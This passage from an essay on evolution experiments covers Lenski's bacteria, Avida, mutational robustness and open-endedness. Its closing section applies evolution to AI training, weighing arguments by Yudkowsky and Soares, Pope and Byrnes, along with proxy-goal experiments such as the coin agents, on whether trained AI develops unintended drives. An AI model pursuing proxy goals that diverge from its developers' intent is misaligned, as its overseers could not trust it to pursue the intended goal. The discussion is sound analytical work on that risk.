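Parke makes a related argument that calling a study an "experiment" or a "simulation" is little guide to how far its results extend. Lenski's group drew two different conclusions from the same bacteria. Three of the 12 populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and the researchers inferred that related disease-causing bacteria might evolve higher rates by the same mechanism. Cell size also sometimes increased in steps. In one population it was stable for 300 generations, rose by more than 25% over the next 100, and was then stable for another 300. The researchers suggested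 that rare beneficial mutations, spreading quickly, might also explain some sudden changes in the fossil record. That inference depends on whether the fossil populations had stable environments and rare beneficial mutations, and hardly at all on whether they resembled *E. coli*.

Programming errors can alter the course of evolution in computer experiments, a hazard that biological evolution doesn't have. In *Digital Evolution*, Adami recalls leaving early versions of Avida to run overnight and finding in the morning that evolution had taken a strange path because of a programming error.

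### Did the rewards fix the outcome?

In 2014, Winston Ewert, a proponent of intelligent design, objected that the researchers had deliberately studied a function that organisms could build from simpler ones. Lenski and colleagues had already replied to this point in their 2003 paper, saying that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. *Once again, desperately dissing Avida*, a Panda's Thumb blog post defending the experiment, adds that each of the 23 successful populations evolved a different program for EQU, and none matched the researchers' own 19-instruction version.

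The rewards did not determine the route to EQU. It appeared after as few as 51 genetic changes in one population and as many as 721 in another, and 27 of the 50 populations never evolved it. But whether EQU evolved at all did depend on the rewards, and the experiment does not estimate how often such a convenient series of rewarded steps occurs in nature. This objection applies less to the later Avida runs with parasites.

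### Mutational robustness in viroids and viruses

One prediction that researchers confirmed in Avida has also held in living things. At high mutation rates, a genotype that replicates slowly but tolerates mutations can beat a faster one that does not. Suppose each copy has U mutations on average, a share d of them are fatal, and the rest have no effect. A genotype that replicates at rate w then grows at about

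w · e^(−Ud)

For example, a fast genotype might have w = 2 and d = 0.8, and a robust one w = 1.25 and d = 0.3. With 0.5 mutations per copy, the fast genotype has a growth factor of 1.34 and the robust one 1.08. With 2 mutations per copy, the factors are 0.40 and 0.69. Both genotypes shrink at this higher mutation rate, but the robust one shrinks more slowly and takes over the remaining population.

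In 2001, Claus Wilke and colleagues evolved 40 pairs of Avida populations, with one population in each pair mutating four times as fast as the other. In 12 pairs, the main genotype from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made the two genotypes in each of these pairs compete and raised the mutation rate, the slower one eventually won in every case. They called this "survival of the flattest" because the winners occupied flat regions of the fitness landscape, where a mutation has little effect on fitness.

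Francisco Codoñer and colleagues tested the prediction in 2006 with viroids, small infectious RNA molecules that attack plants. They infected chrysanthemums with two species, one that multiplied quickly and varied little and another that multiplied slowly and varied a lot. The slower species gained the advantage when ultraviolet light raised the mutation rate. A year later, Rafael Sanjuán and colleagues reported a similar reversal between two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, an RNA virus of livestock, after adding chemicals that cause mutations. Canino-Koning and colleagues mention another test in viruses that infect bacteria.

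The livestock virus provides the cleaner comparison, because two species of viroid differ in many ways besides robustness. *Quasispecies Theory and the Behavior of RNA Viruses* describes earlier experiments on the same virus in which variants with high fitness stayed rare within a complex population, so measuring each variant in isolation can wrongly predict which will spread. These results are good evidence that Avida can reveal a real evolutionary effect and its direction, but Avida cannot predict the mutation rate at which a virus will cross over.

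### Specialisation in microbes

Experiments with microbes also test whether varied conditions favour generalists. In a 2002 review of selection experiments, Rees Kassen concluded that specialists often evolve in constant environments and generalists in variable ones. The Avida populations that switched between two environments, however, mostly stayed specialised, perhaps because the researchers had built in strong trade-offs. Microbes don't necessarily face such trade-offs, since being able to use one food need not make a microbe worse at using another.

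Lenski's bacteria show what happens when conditions hardly vary. Researchers had measured the bacteria's respiration on other foods after 20,000 generations and found widespread declines, which they attributed mainly to trade-offs with growth on glucose. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, discovered that respiration was a poor measure. It had fallen even on glucose, although the bacteria's competitive fitness there had risen by about 70%. When they measured growth directly, they got a different picture:

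| Bacteria | Cases of faster growth than the ancestor | Cases of slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| All lines, 20,000 generations | 165 | 99 |
| All lines, 50,000 generations | 119 | 167 |
| Lines with normal mutation rates, 50,000 generations | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators, 50,000 generations | 39 | 115 |

The mutators are lines with faulty DNA repair, which can raise mutation rates about a hundredfold. Their heavy losses suggest that random mutations gradually damaged abilities that selection no longer maintained. Ostrowski and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Avida. Cooper, who worked on the earlier respiration study, accepts the new evidence but still thinks trade-offs contributed to some early losses.

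The bacteria gained more than the digital organisms did. For the first 20,000 generations, adapting to a single food more often improved growth on other foods than reduced it. By 50,000 generations, bacteria from four populations could grow on several substances that the ancestor could not use within the 48-hour test. Cooper explains that a cell living on glucose still has to build all its components, so selection preserves much of its chemistry, including reactions that help with other foods. In Avida, selection preserves an unrewarded logic function only if its instructions also serve a rewarded one.

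So a constant environment can broaden an organism's abilities, at least for a while, if the abilities share machinery, but predicting which ones will benefit is hard. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* starts from the principle that similar tasks should interfere with each other less. Leiby and Marx calculated how similarly a cell uses glucose and each of the other foods, but the similarity did not predict which growth rates would rise or fall.

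### Why novelty runs out

Unlike biological evolution, artificial systems tend to level off. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) observed that simulations had difficulty capturing the growth of complexity in nature, and raised the question of whether they were realistic enough. One simple explanation is that artificial systems contain a limited number of things to discover. An Avida organism that performs all nine functions can improve only by copying itself faster, and POET's walker has only a limited range of terrain to cross.

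Scale could also be a limit. An Avida population of 3,600 that lasts 16,000 generations produces about 57 million offspring, and one of Lenski's flasks produces several times as many cells in a day. Populations of a few thousand also lose more useful variants to chance than larger ones do. *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* explains that once an Avida world is full, each newborn program replaces a random organism. A useful variant can therefore disappear by bad luck. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one feature at a time. For example, Enhanced POET kept producing new courses for longer than POET did, which suggests that POET's way of describing courses had been one of the limits.

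To measure whether evolution is still producing anything new, researchers first have to exclude changes due to chance. Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed a method in 1998. Each component, such as a gene or a species, has a counter that rises for as long as the component persists. The researchers then run a "shadow" version of the system, in which births, deaths and mutations continue but selection is random. Components count as adaptive only if they persist longer than those in the shadow typically do. If new adaptive components keep appearing and total activity keeps growing, the system is classed as unbounded. Bedau and colleagues classed the fossil record as unbounded, but not an artificial world called Echo.

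In 2019, Emily Dolson and colleagues proposed measuring change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity separately, because a single number may not show which of these a system produces. Their measures count only lineages that survive for some time. A system that cycles between old solutions would score high on change but low on novelty.

Even with a good measure, it is hard to know whether a slowing trend will stop. Wiser, Dolson and colleagues, in *The Boundedness Illusion*, warn that projecting a ceiling from early evolution underestimates what a population can still achieve. Consider two made-up curves for fitness after t generations:

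- 1 + 0.8t / (t + 3,000)
- (1 + 0.005t)^0.115

Both give about 1.32 after 2,000 generations and 1.70 after 20,000. After a million generations, the first gives 1.80, its ceiling, while the second gives 2.66 and is still rising. Growth may therefore continue after it seems to level off in a short run, and continued growth doesn't rule out a later ceiling.

Recent claims are more optimistic. The 2024 position paper *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* argues that the ingredients are now in place for AI systems that a human observer would find open-ended. That year, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues also used a model trained on images and text to search for artificial worlds whose appearance keeps changing in ways the model represents as new. They reported finding simple grid worlds that were more open-ended by this measure than the classic example, Conway's Game of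 Life. However, an image can keep changing without anything in it becoming more complex or better adapted.

Some systems, such as Digital Red Queen (2026) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), use a language model to write the mutations. The model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and code, so some of what looks like invention may be the rediscovery of ideas people have already had.

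### From evolution to trained AI systems

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human evolution to argue that AI developers will not get the goals they train for. One of their examples is sweetness. Selection favoured a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but people went on to invent sucralose, which satisfies the taste and supplies almost none. The argument needs roughly these premises:

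1. Training selects for behaviour and leaves open which internal drives produce it.
2. Many different drives produce equally good behaviour during training.
3. A more capable agent will have new options that separate its drives from the training objective.
4. Nobody can predict in advance which drives will result, and very few of the possibilities would be good for humans.

The coin and cheese experiments support the second premise and part of the third, since agents with a proxy goal did well until pursuing the proxy no longer achieved the intended goal. But the researchers moved the coin themselves, so these experiments don't show an agent using its own abilities to create the equivalent of sucralose.

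The same experiments count somewhat against the claim that drives are unpredictable, since moving the coin in a small share of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that developers cannot always generate the situations that reveal a proxy. Even so, predictability is a matter of degree and depends on the training. An agent in a maze provides no evidence about whether most possible drives would be bad for humans.

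In essays from 2022 and 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training. He argues that selection acted only on genomes, while a person's values come from learning within a lifetime, and he thinks this learning is the better analogy for AI training. He adds that each person learns from scratch, so a modern person who loves ice cream is more like the product of a new training run on different data than an ancestral human placed in a new environment.

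The experiments with evolved rewards support Pope's premise that evolution and learning are separate processes. In the hungry-thirsty world, the best inherited reward already differed from fitness before the animal had learned anything. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no stage in which a reward evolves. But the coin agents had no genome either, and they still learned a proxy. Researchers also tested the same trained network in new levels, so the objection about ice cream doesn't apply to that experiment. Pope's argument therefore removes evolved rewards as a reason to expect divergent goals in ordinary reinforcement learning, but agents can still learn a proxy during training.

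Pope also disputes the "sharp left turn", Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will at some point extend rapidly to many new fields while its good behaviour does not. Human abilities grew very quickly compared with the pace of evolution. Pope attributes this to culture. Nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, until humans began to pass on and accumulate knowledge. AI developers already carry what a network has learned from one stage of training to the next, so he does not expect a comparable jump.

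Few of the experiments bear on this premise, since most contain nothing like culture. XLand's agents imitate their predecessors, which is a crude form of culture, but five generations are far too few to show whether abilities could suddenly take off. Pope's premise would also be less likely to hold for AI systems that kept learning on their own and shared what they learned.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposed a different analogy in his 2021 essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. In his analogy, developers play the role of the genome by writing the learning algorithm and the reward, and training corresponds to a lifetime. Evolution searched for the learning algorithm that the brain runs, but Byrnes expects people to write the algorithm for AGI themselves, partly because an automated search would take so much computing. If one training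 run took a week, for instance, testing 100 algorithms in each of 1,000 generations would take 100,000 weeks, or about 1,900 years if the runs went one after another.

In most of the reinforcement learning experiments, people wrote the learning algorithms. AdA is a partial exception, because training produced a network that could itself learn new tasks. An outer training process can therefore find a useful learner without testing thousands of complete training runs.

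Byrnes does not think his analogy makes AI safe, because a learner can still come to want something other than what its reward was meant to encourage. The evolved-reward experiments also suggest that the best reward for a limited learner can differ from the final aim, so developers may have good reasons to reward things they don't ultimately want. Stooke and colleagues did this when they rewarded early XLand agents for making their goals false again.
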